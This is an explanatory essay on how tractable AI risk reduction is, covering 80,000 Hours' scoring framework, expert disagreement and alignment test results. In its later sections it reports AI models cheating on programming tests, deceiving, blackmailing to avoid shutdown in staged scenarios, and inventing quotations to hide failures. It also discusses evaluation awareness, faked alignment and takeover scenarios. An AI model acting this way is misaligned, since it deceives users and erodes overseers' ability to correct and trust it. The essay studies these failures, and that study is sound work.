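# How tractable is AI risk? Disputes over whether extra work can reduce it

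## How tractability is defined and scored

Cause prioritization means comparing the world's problems to decide where extra work or money does most good, and the differences can be large. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, compares charities that can save a child's life for $3,000 with health agencies in rich countries, which will spend over $1 million to save a life. Health programmes have trial data, but there is none for a catastrophe that has never happened, so people who want to compare it with malaria estimate three things separately: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem (scale), how few people and how little money now go to it (neglectedness), and how much of the problem extra effort would solve (tractability).

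AI risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual worry is that companies are training systems to pursue long-term goals and have no reliable way to choose what those goals will be. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. AI risk reduction includes alignment, policy and slowing development. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. A risk of that size would make the problem enormous in scale, but it wouldn't by itself mean that more people should work on it, because their work might barely change the risk.

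### The three factors

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into numbers with help from staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Until early 2017, 80,000 Hours scored tractability by a qualitative system. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* (2017) announced a replacement: the percentage of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go to it. 80,000 Hours calls this "solvability". The new definition let the three factors multiply together exactly, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out:

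- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person

In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves good done per extra person, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know. A donor can replace "extra person" with "extra dollar".

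*A cause can be too neglected* points out that the formula holds by definition, because its terms cancel whatever the numbers are. It breaks down only for a problem that nobody works on yet, where the first person is an infinite percentage increase. Some critics go further and argue that anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows what an extra person would achieve, and so should estimate that directly. They are right where good data exist, but for AI risk they don't. People can at least argue about what would happen if the field doubled, whereas most would have little to say about what another $1,000 would do.

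80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two points are a factor of ten. Adding scores then does the work of multiplying the factors. The rubric for solvability is short:

| Solvability score | Share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.01% |

The shares are expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores 6, the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. This matters for AI risk because much of the hope of reducing it rests on research that may achieve nothing.

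"Effort" here means direct effort, by people who are trying to solve the problem. Other work may help by accident. For instance, hardly anyone works specifically on the causes of ageing, but biomedical research in general has probably done more against ageing than those few specialists have. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it in solvability, because doubling a small group of specialists changes less if most of the useful work happens elsewhere. AI companies do a good deal of this indirect work. They need their models to follow instructions in order to sell them, and most now use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

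80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires predicting the future, whereas existing staff and budgets can be counted. In a field that depends on new techniques, the score is a judgement call, ideally based on a survey of experts.

### The 2017 scores for AI risk

80,000 Hours made that judgement in a 2017 profile of AI risk by Robert Wiblin. It gave these scores:

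- Scale: 15 out of 16. Wiblin put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. On the scale rubric, removing a 1% risk of extinction earns 14 and removing a 10% risk earns 16, so 15 stands for roughly 3%.
- Neglectedness: 8 out of 12, for about $10 million a year and fewer than 100 people.
- Solvability: 4 out of 8. A doubling of effort would cut the risk by around 1%.

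The total is 27, which can be converted back into a reduction in risk. Cutting a 3% risk by a hundredth of its size lowers it by 0.03 percentage points. If that takes 100 extra people, each accounts for about 0.0003 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same answer, although 80,000 Hours advises readers to use the scores to compare problems and not to rely on the absolute figures.

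Wiblin defended the solvability score in general terms, arguing that so few people had worked on the problem that the easiest discoveries remained, and that early research had already clarified how intelligent systems could go wrong. Wiblin also conceded that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

The field has grown a lot since then. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people in 2022, cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100, and now guesses that "a few thousand" work on major AI risks. The following calculation is an illustration, not a score from 80,000 Hours. The neglectedness rubric gives 1,000 people a score of 6 and 10,000 people a score of 4, so 3,000 people would score about 5. With the other two scores unchanged, the total falls from 27 to 24. Three points are a factor of about 30, so an extra person now does about a thirtieth as much good as in 2017. To offset this, solvability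 would have to rise from 4 to 7, meaning that doubling the effort would have to remove about 30% of the risk instead of 1%.

The score falls slightly further when neglectedness is measured by spending. 80,000 Hours puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion a year, which gives a neglectedness score of 4, and its rule is to use whichever column gives the lower score. The total is then 23, and doubling the effort would have to solve the entire problem to restore the 2017 figure. A higher estimate of the risk offsets only some of this, since going from 3% to 10% adds a single point. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call and a gap of four as reasonable grounds for preferring one of them, so growth in the field has been enough to change how AI risk compares with other problems. AI risk is still not a poor problem to work on, because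 by the same conversion table a total of 24 is worth about 10,000 years of healthy life for each year that one person works.

All of this depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. This is easy to get wrong with AI, because the 2025 count of 1,100 covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, while the estimate of a few thousand includes people who work on AI risks other than loss of control. Someone who divides the scale of every AI catastrophe among self-described alignment researchers will overstate each researcher's usefulness.

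The everyday meanings of importance, tractability and neglectedness also overlap. A problem that few people work on looks important because it remains unsolved, and tractable because nobody has tried the best ideas yet. A careless scorer can therefore rate it higher on all three factors just because few people work on it.

80,000 Hours now argues for tractability in words. Its current profile lists things that people could do. On the technical side these include:

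- training methods that give models safer goals
- "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- monitoring, and confining a model to an environment where it can do little harm

The policy measures on the list include audits, liability law, whistleblower protection, controls on computing power and international agreements. The profile also cites evidence against tractability from the 2023 survey, in which most respondents thought alignment was harder, or much harder, than other problems in AI.

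A list like this is good evidence that people have something to try, but weak evidence of how much of the risk doubling the work would remove, since a long list is compatible with both 0.1% and 30%. 80,000 Hours argues that although the problem may be extremely difficult, the stakes could justify many more people working on it even if the chance of success is low. That is a sound argument about the product of the three factors, but it relies on scale and gives no reason to think the problem is more solvable. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that it is much harder to know whether work is making progress on AI risk than on global health or factory farming.

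A low solvability score does not mean that the world should spend less on a problem. Suppose one person thinks 100 researchers would nearly solve it, and another thinks it will take a million. The first person expects more from each researcher added today. The second may well want far more total spending, because they expect the thousandth researcher to be nearly as useful as the first.

### How far tractability can vary

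The solvability rubric covers a ten-thousandfold range, from 0.01% to 100%. Thomas Kwa has argued that most problems worth analysing fall within a much narrower, hundredfold range. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem.

Doubling the resources devoted to a baseline problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable yields 1% per doubling, so solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks few problems are that intractable if they can be solved at all. For example, with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of founding a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by one doubling, but large and neglected problems are rarely that easy to solve. Most problems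 should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, or between 4 and 8 on the rubric.

If this is right, the 2017 score of 4 already puts AI risk at the bottom of the normal range. Anyone who wants to go much lower has to say what makes AI risk an exception. Kwa allows for three kinds:

- Returns may not be logarithmic. Clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per load from start to finish. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, going from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a lot.
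- The problem may have no solution, even in theory.
- Nobody may have a plan of attack. Physicists do not work on teleportation, because they would not know where to begin.

People who think alignment is hopeless with current methods are in effect claiming that the last of these exceptions applies, or sometimes the second. The list of approaches in 80,000 Hours' profile is only a partial answer to them, because a workable approach can still reduce risk only so far. For example, no amount of alignment research will stop a careless developer from releasing a system without using it. The hundredfold range is therefore a safer assumption for AI risk reduction as a whole than for alignment research alone.

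The rule can also be abused. Suppose an advocate widens "preventing an AI catastrophe" to "making sure the long-run future goes as well as possible", and the wider problem is a thousand times larger in scale. By the rule of thumb, its tractability can be at most a hundred times lower, so its total score is at least ten times higher, even though the same people are doing the same work. Kwa's argument is best treated as a starting guess for someone who knows little about a problem's structure, and they should replace it once they learn more.

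### Uncertainty about difficulty

Preventing an AI catastrophe may be more like proving a theorem than handing out bed nets. Most of the value could arrive when the methods become good enough, and 90% of a solution might be worth little. For a problem like this, treating a single best guess at the difficulty as fact leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment needs 50% more effort than the world is on course to put in. They would conclude that a 50% increase would secure the full value of a solution. If their guess were slightly below what the world will put in anyway, they would conclude that extra effort is worth nothing.

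It is better to spread probability over a range of difficulties. If the effort required could lie anywhere between *x* and *y*, with every doubling in between equally likely, then raising total effort from *a* to *b* within that range increases the chance of success by log(*b*/*a*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*). The less people know about the difficulty, the less they should expect any particular increase in effort to be decisive. One more doubling adds ten percentage points if the range spans ten doublings, but only five if it spans twenty.

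Averaging each factor separately causes a different error. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, alignment is easy, the risk is 2%, and doubling the effort would remove half of it. In the second, alignment is hard, the risk is 90%, and doubling the effort would remove 0.5% of it. The average risk is 46% and the average solvability is about 25%, which multiply to a reduction of nearly 12 percentage points. The correct figure is about 0.7 points, because doubling the effort would lower the risk by one point in the easy world and by less than half a point in the hard one. Multiplying the averages gives too high a figure because the risk is large only in the world where extra effort removes little of it.

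A worked example with invented numbers avoids both errors. Someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is safe without extra work, because the effort people will make anyway is enough. They think there is another 30% chance that the problem is hopeless, so that no achievable effort would help. They spread the remaining 40% evenly over the next ten doublings of effort. Each doubling then covers 4%, so the next one has a 4% chance of averting a catastrophe. The table compares this person with a pessimist and an optimist.

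| View | Safe without extra work | Hopeless | Within the next ten doublings | Risk without extra work | Risk averted by the next doubling | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 4 points | 5.7% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 1 point | 1.1% |
| Optimist | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 point | 5% |

Solvability is the risk averted divided by the risk that exists without extra work: 4 out of 70 for the undecided person, 1 out of 90 for the pessimist and 1 out of 20 for the optimist. The pessimist and the optimist both expect the next doubling to avert one percentage point of risk, a quarter of what the undecided person expects. The pessimist expects less than the undecided person because solvability is lower, at 1.1% rather than 5.7%, even though scale is a little higher. The optimist expects less mainly because scale is lower, with a risk of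 20% rather than 70%, while solvability is almost the same.

An optimist who has already lowered the risk to 20% because alignment is going well should not also lower solvability because extra work is unnecessary, since that would count the same good news twice. Pessimists can make a similar mistake. They can measure scale by only the part of the risk that people could still remove, which is 10% for the pessimist in the table. Solvability must then refer to that part too, which makes it 10% per doubling, and the product is still one percentage point. Keeping solvability at 1.1% while shrinking the scale would deduct the hopeless cases twice.

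Strong opinions lower the tractability score less than one might expect. Moving from indecision to 80% confidence in either direction divides the value of the next doubling by four, a drop of just over one point on 80,000 Hours' scale. Dividing it by a hundred would require leaving only a 0.4% probability for all the cases in which extra effort could matter, which is a great deal of confidence about a technology that keeps surprising the people who build it.

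The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the 40% is spread evenly over ten doublings, which was chosen for convenience. If the whole 40% lay within the next two doublings, each would avert 20 percentage points. If it all lay beyond the fifth, the next doubling alone would avert nothing, and for a field of 3,000 people five doublings already means about 100,000. The example also assumes that extra work never makes matters worse, and it leaves out partial progress, though 80,000 Hours hopes that many small safety improvements could together reduce the risk a lot. A scorer therefore most needs evidence about how likely it is that effort would make the difference, and how far beyond the current level that effort would have to go.

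## What experts say about how hard AI risk is to reduce

Some of the people who have worked longest on AI risk think no realistic amount of alignment research will prevent a catastrophe. Others think the work AI companies already do will probably be enough. Both views imply that extra alignment research would change little. Researchers with views between these two think the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it.

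### Why MIRI expects alignment research to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. They present their case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" in the title is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case more briefly.

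The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model starts as billions of random numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model reliably gives useful answers. Engineers choose which behaviour to reward, but not the aims that produce it, and they cannot yet work out those aims from the numbers.

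Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than for energy itself, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. An AI that learned to win people's approval could likewise end up with a strange aim that happened to coincide with approval during training. With enough power, it might satisfy that aim in ways that leave no room for people.

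MIRI also expects that any system able to carry out long, difficult projects will be persistent, because such projects keep running into obstacles. People who try to shut such a system down or change its aims would also be obstacles to it.

The comparison with evolution has limits. MIRI accepts that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also notice a bad result and retrain the model, which evolution could not do. MIRI replies that retraining works only while a model is too weak to resist it.

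Companies now fix their models by trial and error, and MIRI thinks the failures that matter most cannot show up early enough for this to work. A system that is too weak to seize power has good reason to behave well whatever its aims are, especially when it knows it is being watched, so its good behavior reveals little about what it would do with power. To find out how a system behaves when it is able to take over, developers would have to build one that is able to. Yudkowsky writes in his essay *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

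MIRI's last argument is that there may not be enough time. It would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but it thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. It doubts that money would speed this up much, because few people can tell a real solution from a plausible one. Whoever ran a crash programme would have to find those few among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas.

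That doubt about money is the part most relevant to tractability. MIRI believes that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, so it is relying on Kwa's exception for problems that nobody has a plan to attack. The weakest part of its argument is the sharp line between systems that are too weak to be dangerous and systems that developers get only one try at. If ability grows gradually and unevenly, some systems will fail in serious but survivable ways, and developers can learn from those failures.

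### Halting development as the alternative

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90%, but only "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". They think governments could prevent extinction by banning the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. As a first step, they want governments to create an "off switch" by tracking specialised AI hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance how to order a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in how countries handled the Cold War and the depletion of the ozone layer.

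Technical tractability is how much of the risk we would remove by doubling research on making AI safe. Political tractability is how much we would remove by doubling efforts to get governments and companies to act, including by slowing AI development. MIRI rates technical tractability close to zero, but that doesn't settle how high political tractability is.

A person can be as pessimistic as MIRI about alignment and still find AI risk about as tractable as 80,000 Hours once did, provided that a halt to AI development would last until the technical problem was solved. Suppose someone thinks alignment research is useless and puts the risk at 90% unless governments halt development. They give the campaign for a halt a 1% chance of success. If doubling the campaign raised that chance to 2%, it would avert about 0.9 percentage points of risk, or 1% of the total. That gives a solvability score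 of 4, the score Wiblin gave AI risk in 2017.

MIRI has changed its own work accordingly. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to alignment within about three years. It worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment from 2013 to 2018, and began trying more engineering-heavy approaches in 2017. By 2020 its leaders doubted that they or the wider field would succeed in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

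ChatGPT then got politicians and the public talking about extinction. MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" in this and in 2023 adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and continued research, though research would probably be a lower priority than the other two. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same explanation, that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments. In 2025 its governance team drafted such an international agreement.

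An organisation that gives lower priority to work it pioneered is probably sincere, and MIRI had watched the field for longer than anyone else. But the failure of its own research is only weak evidence about other people's methods, most of which are different. The change of strategy also shows only that MIRI prefers politics to research, and someone who thinks research is hopeless will prefer almost any alternative, even one that is very unlikely to work.

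### The case that alignment is going well

Adrià Garriga-Alonso used to work at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Garriga-Alonso's argument starts from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of human text. Researchers once worried that an AI that learned by trial and error in simulations would never grasp human values. Models that learn from text come to understand those values well, and Garriga-Alonso thinks the later stages of training then push models towards good behaviour without much difficulty. He argues that models have become better at following their developers' wishes as companies have trained them harder, the opposite of what the classic argument implied. Many models also write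 out their reasoning before they answer. He sees no power-seeking plans in that reasoning, even though the models were trained on plenty of text arguing that an AI would make such plans.

He expects this to last because each model is only a little more capable than the one before. A well-behaved model can help supervise and train its successor, which can do the same for the next. He also thinks developers can "fail at it many times and still be OK". New models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly on older ones, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else.

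Garriga-Alonso still wants companies to take the obvious precautions and watch for warning signs. But he thinks people who are deciding what to work on should choose other problems, such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, or the risk of one person gaining permanent power over everyone.

Garriga-Alonso posted the argument online in November 2025 and invited people to attack it. Some readers denied that current models were aligned at all. One had asked a chatbot for quotations from a long document. The chatbot could not read the file, so it made up quotations, then made up more when the user asked for longer ones. Garriga-Alonso mostly put this down to unreliability. But a system that covers a failure with a convincing answer is not doing what its user wants, whether the problem is called unreliability or misalignment.

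Other readers argued that even perfect behaviour today would prove little. A chess program steers towards good endgames only once it is strong enough to recognise them. Current models may likewise leave seizing power out of their reasoning because they are too weak to succeed, not because their aims are good. Garriga-Alonso replied that the models have already learned the theory and should at least mention the idea if they were inclined towards it. Its absence is some evidence of good aims, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reveals what drives the model.

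The idea that each model can align the next also has a weakness, because it works only if errors stay small across generations. A model with a slightly inaccurate representation of what people want could train a successor with a worse one, and the result would still meet the first model's standards. Garriga-Alonso granted that the process might be unstable and that nobody had yet tested it on systems that keep learning after release.

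One reader proposed a scenario to clarify the disagreement over whether developers could make a very powerful AI do something specific and unusual. The reader asked whether a company, using present methods and their likely successors, could build an AI that would prevent anyone from building a rival until 2125, interfere with human life as little as possible, and then delete itself. Among people who had read the same research, one put the chance of success below 50% and another put it at about 95%.

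The most practical objection was that every company and government building such systems would have to adopt a solution in every model, including experimental ones. Even if Garriga-Alonso is right about the technical problem, a good deal of risk could remain. He has since edited a footnote in his post to call that footnote naive, and added that the rest of the post may be too.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a similar shift in January 2026, when he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer reports that he finds current models more aligned than he had expected and is optimistic about using AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

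A roughly sevenfold drop lowers 80,000 Hours' score for scale by a little under two points. It doesn't change the solvability score, because it doesn't show how far extra work would reduce the remaining 5–8%.

### The case that risk depends on effort

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has told Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five possible situations that differ in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover.

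| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong cooperation | Spend about 10 years on safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of 1 to 3 years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of 2 to 9 months on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested | Use limited computing power to reduce the worst risks |
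| E | Almost nobody | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A (a decade of cooperation) and 75% under Plan E (almost no effort). On these figures, there is a 25% chance that the world would be fine even under Plan E, a 7% chance that even Plan A would fail, and a 68% chance that the outcome depends on effort. MIRI would put the 7% much higher, at least for a plan that still ends in building superintelligence, and Garriga-Alonso would put the 25% higher.

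Greenblatt's figures don't give a solvability score, because the steps between plans are not doublings of effort. Going from Plan E to Plan A removes about nine-tenths of the risk. If one doubling could do that, AI risk would score nearly 8 out of 8. If it took ten doublings and each removed an equal share, solvability would be about 9% and the score just under 6. If it took twenty, the score would be just over 5. The figures don't indicate how many doublings it would take, and the change may not depend on the amount of effort at all. Governments could start to cooperate because of a frightening accident, or refuse to however many people lobbied them.

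The figures also start from almost no effort, so part of the 68% may be risk that people already working on the problem will remove anyway. The two worlds would probably differ in other ways too, since countries that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would presumably handle many other dangers better.

After weighing how likely each situation is, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which gives a large role to the staff and leaders of AI companies. He does not recommend that everyone campaign for Plan A. People choosing what to work on should reason this way, because even a plan that would remove most of the risk is a poor choice for them if their work would hardly change the chance of it happening.

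Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, also thinks that safe AI is possible and that the obstacle is political. He said in December 2025 that we will not get it without regulation, because companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. This is a standard for acceptable risk rather than a claim about how hard the risk is to reduce. Cutting a 10% risk to 1% would leave it far above Russell's standard but would still provide nine-tenths of the benefit of removing it.

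An older survey suggests that many AI researchers shared some of these concerns. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The team described Russell's argument that a machine with an incomplete objective will often push to extremes whatever the objective leaves out, and asked how hard this problem was compared with others in AI. Most respondents called it harder or much harder. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

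The two answers are compatible, because the first doubling of a small field can achieve a lot even on a very hard problem. But most of the evidence that Garriga-Alonso and his critics argue about didn't exist when the respondents judged the problem. Most respondents were also experts in building AI, which doesn't make them experts in how much safety work would help.

### Christiano's warning

Not all experts kept the optimism of early 2026. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of its foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports on his lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that the risk would stay "exceptionally high"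 even if governments intervened to slow it.

In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. He describes the risk of takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies press on at full speed. His main near-term worry is that AI systems are doing more and more of the work of improving AI, which could greatly speed up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

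Tractability depends heavily on timing. If the danger is a year away, research that takes five years to produce results will help very little, and training new researchers will help less than redirecting existing ones. In Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. But much of Christiano's hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, and more human researchers might add little to that.

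Christiano wants AI companies to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Without better security, a company that delayed releasing a dangerous system might have it stolen by someone less careful. Security and slowing down therefore make each other more valuable, so a score for either one alone will be too low if the other is likely to happen.

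### What can be learned from the disagreement

The estimates look even further apart than they are, because they cover different events and assume different things.

| Source | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Almost no effort to prevent it | 75% |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
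| Dalrymple | Extinction | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation | 7% |
| Median in the 2023 survey | Outcome as bad as extinction | None stated | 5% |

Averaging the estimates in this column would be meaningless, because Greenblatt's alone span most of the range, depending on how much effort he assumes. But MIRI and Dalrymple really do disagree, since both are talking about extinction and neither assumes that the world responds well. They differ mainly over whether the good behaviour of today's models tells us much about systems that could overpower us. Experience cannot settle that yet, because nobody has built such a system and so nobody has a track record of correct predictions about one.

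Experts' motives do not settle the dispute either. Garriga-Alonso points out that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and people who join MIRI were presumably already worried.

The disagreement is still a reason to avoid extreme views. Someone who is 95% sure that alignment is hopeless, or that it will work out anyway, has to explain why so many informed people have looked at the same evidence and concluded otherwise. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, since most of them have spent years on the argument.

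Only Greenblatt's figures compare different amounts of effort. The others mostly concern the scale of the risk. Interviewers keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but for anyone choosing what to work on, it would be more useful to ask how much that likelihood would fall if twice as many people were trying to prevent one.

MIRI, Greenblatt, Russell and Christiano disagree about how hard alignment is, but all of them think that governments or companies could lower the risk a lot by acting differently. Their expertise is a reason to take that view seriously, but it is a much weaker guide to how hard it would be to persuade governments and companies to change. That is a political question, and few of the people in the table have spent their careers on politics.

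## What tests of AI systems show about alignment progress

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligence, but they can test today's models, and the results improved a lot over 2025. Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, he argued from the 2025 results that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

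### Faults that training has removed

Leike had been nervous early in 2025. Companies were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and many researchers feared that this would produce agents that deceive people to pursue their own aims. The first models trained heavily this way gave some support to the fear. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception, and most models of this kind would blackmail people in a staged scenario to avoid a shutdown. Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues, which he now thinks "didn't age well".

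Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing, which uses three models. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and plays it out with the model under test, trying to get it to misbehave. A third model reads the transcript and judges what happened. This lets a company test far more situations than its staff could, but it catches only misbehaviour that the auditor provokes and the judge recognises. He calls the method very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment available.

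By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

Simple changes to training had large effects. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases like the blackmail, in which a model working as an agent harms people to protect itself or its goal. To remove it, Anthropic added examples of good behaviour, new practice scenarios and artificial data for the system that gives out rewards. The misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level when Leike wrote. He credits one researcher, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work.

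The models may have merely learned to recognise a test and behave well during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic found a set of training data that was causing much of this awareness in Opus 4.5 and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have made the results worse, so this is good evidence that the improvement in that model was real.

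### What the tests have not reached

Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what a model produces. Researchers rely on this to write training examples and to check whether a fix has worked. Once models do things that people cannot follow, he expects that improving their alignment will mean optimizing for a score that nobody can check or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 trying to make models better at difficult tasks whose results are hard to judge, and made little progress.

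Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, had put more weight on this limit two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues that the hard part was always going to be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody had yet had to do.

He says the same about hidden bad aims. Researchers had caught models pretending to be aligned, but those models wrote out their plans in their reasoning, where anyone could read them. Fixing such faults shows that developers can correct a model when they can see what is wrong with it, but it is much weaker evidence that they could correct a model that hides its aims well.

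In early 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three sources:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a model with bad aims | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining | 10–15% | Researchers have met only the easy version |
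| Long training on tasks such as running a business rewards a model for gaining power and resources | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

Only the first source of danger has a new figure, and Hubinger had never thought it accounted for most of the danger. He therefore remained mostly as concerned as before, despite two years of encouraging results. Garriga-Alonso looked at much the same results and concluded that present methods would be enough.

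Some of the "easy mode" has since ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released later in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But a computer can check a proof even when few people understand it. Alignment research often has no equivalent check, which is a problem for the plan that Leike and Hubinger both support.

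### Testing the plan to automate alignment research

Leike thinks people need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. They would not need to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. If people could eventually solve the problem, such a model could too, perhaps much faster. This approach, in which AI systems do most of the work, is called automated alignment research.

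Hubinger thinks this plan is very good but not sufficient. Developers would have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of the hard problems. They would also need to understand those problems well enough to tell whether the researcher was doing useful work, and competition between companies might leave it too little time.

Two studies from August 2026 tested different parts of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and inventing claims that a source does not support. All ten already had public tests.

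For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results. The researchers did not let them copy a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

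The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by doing well on a single test. The researchers also hid one test from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten faults. The gains carried over to larger models.

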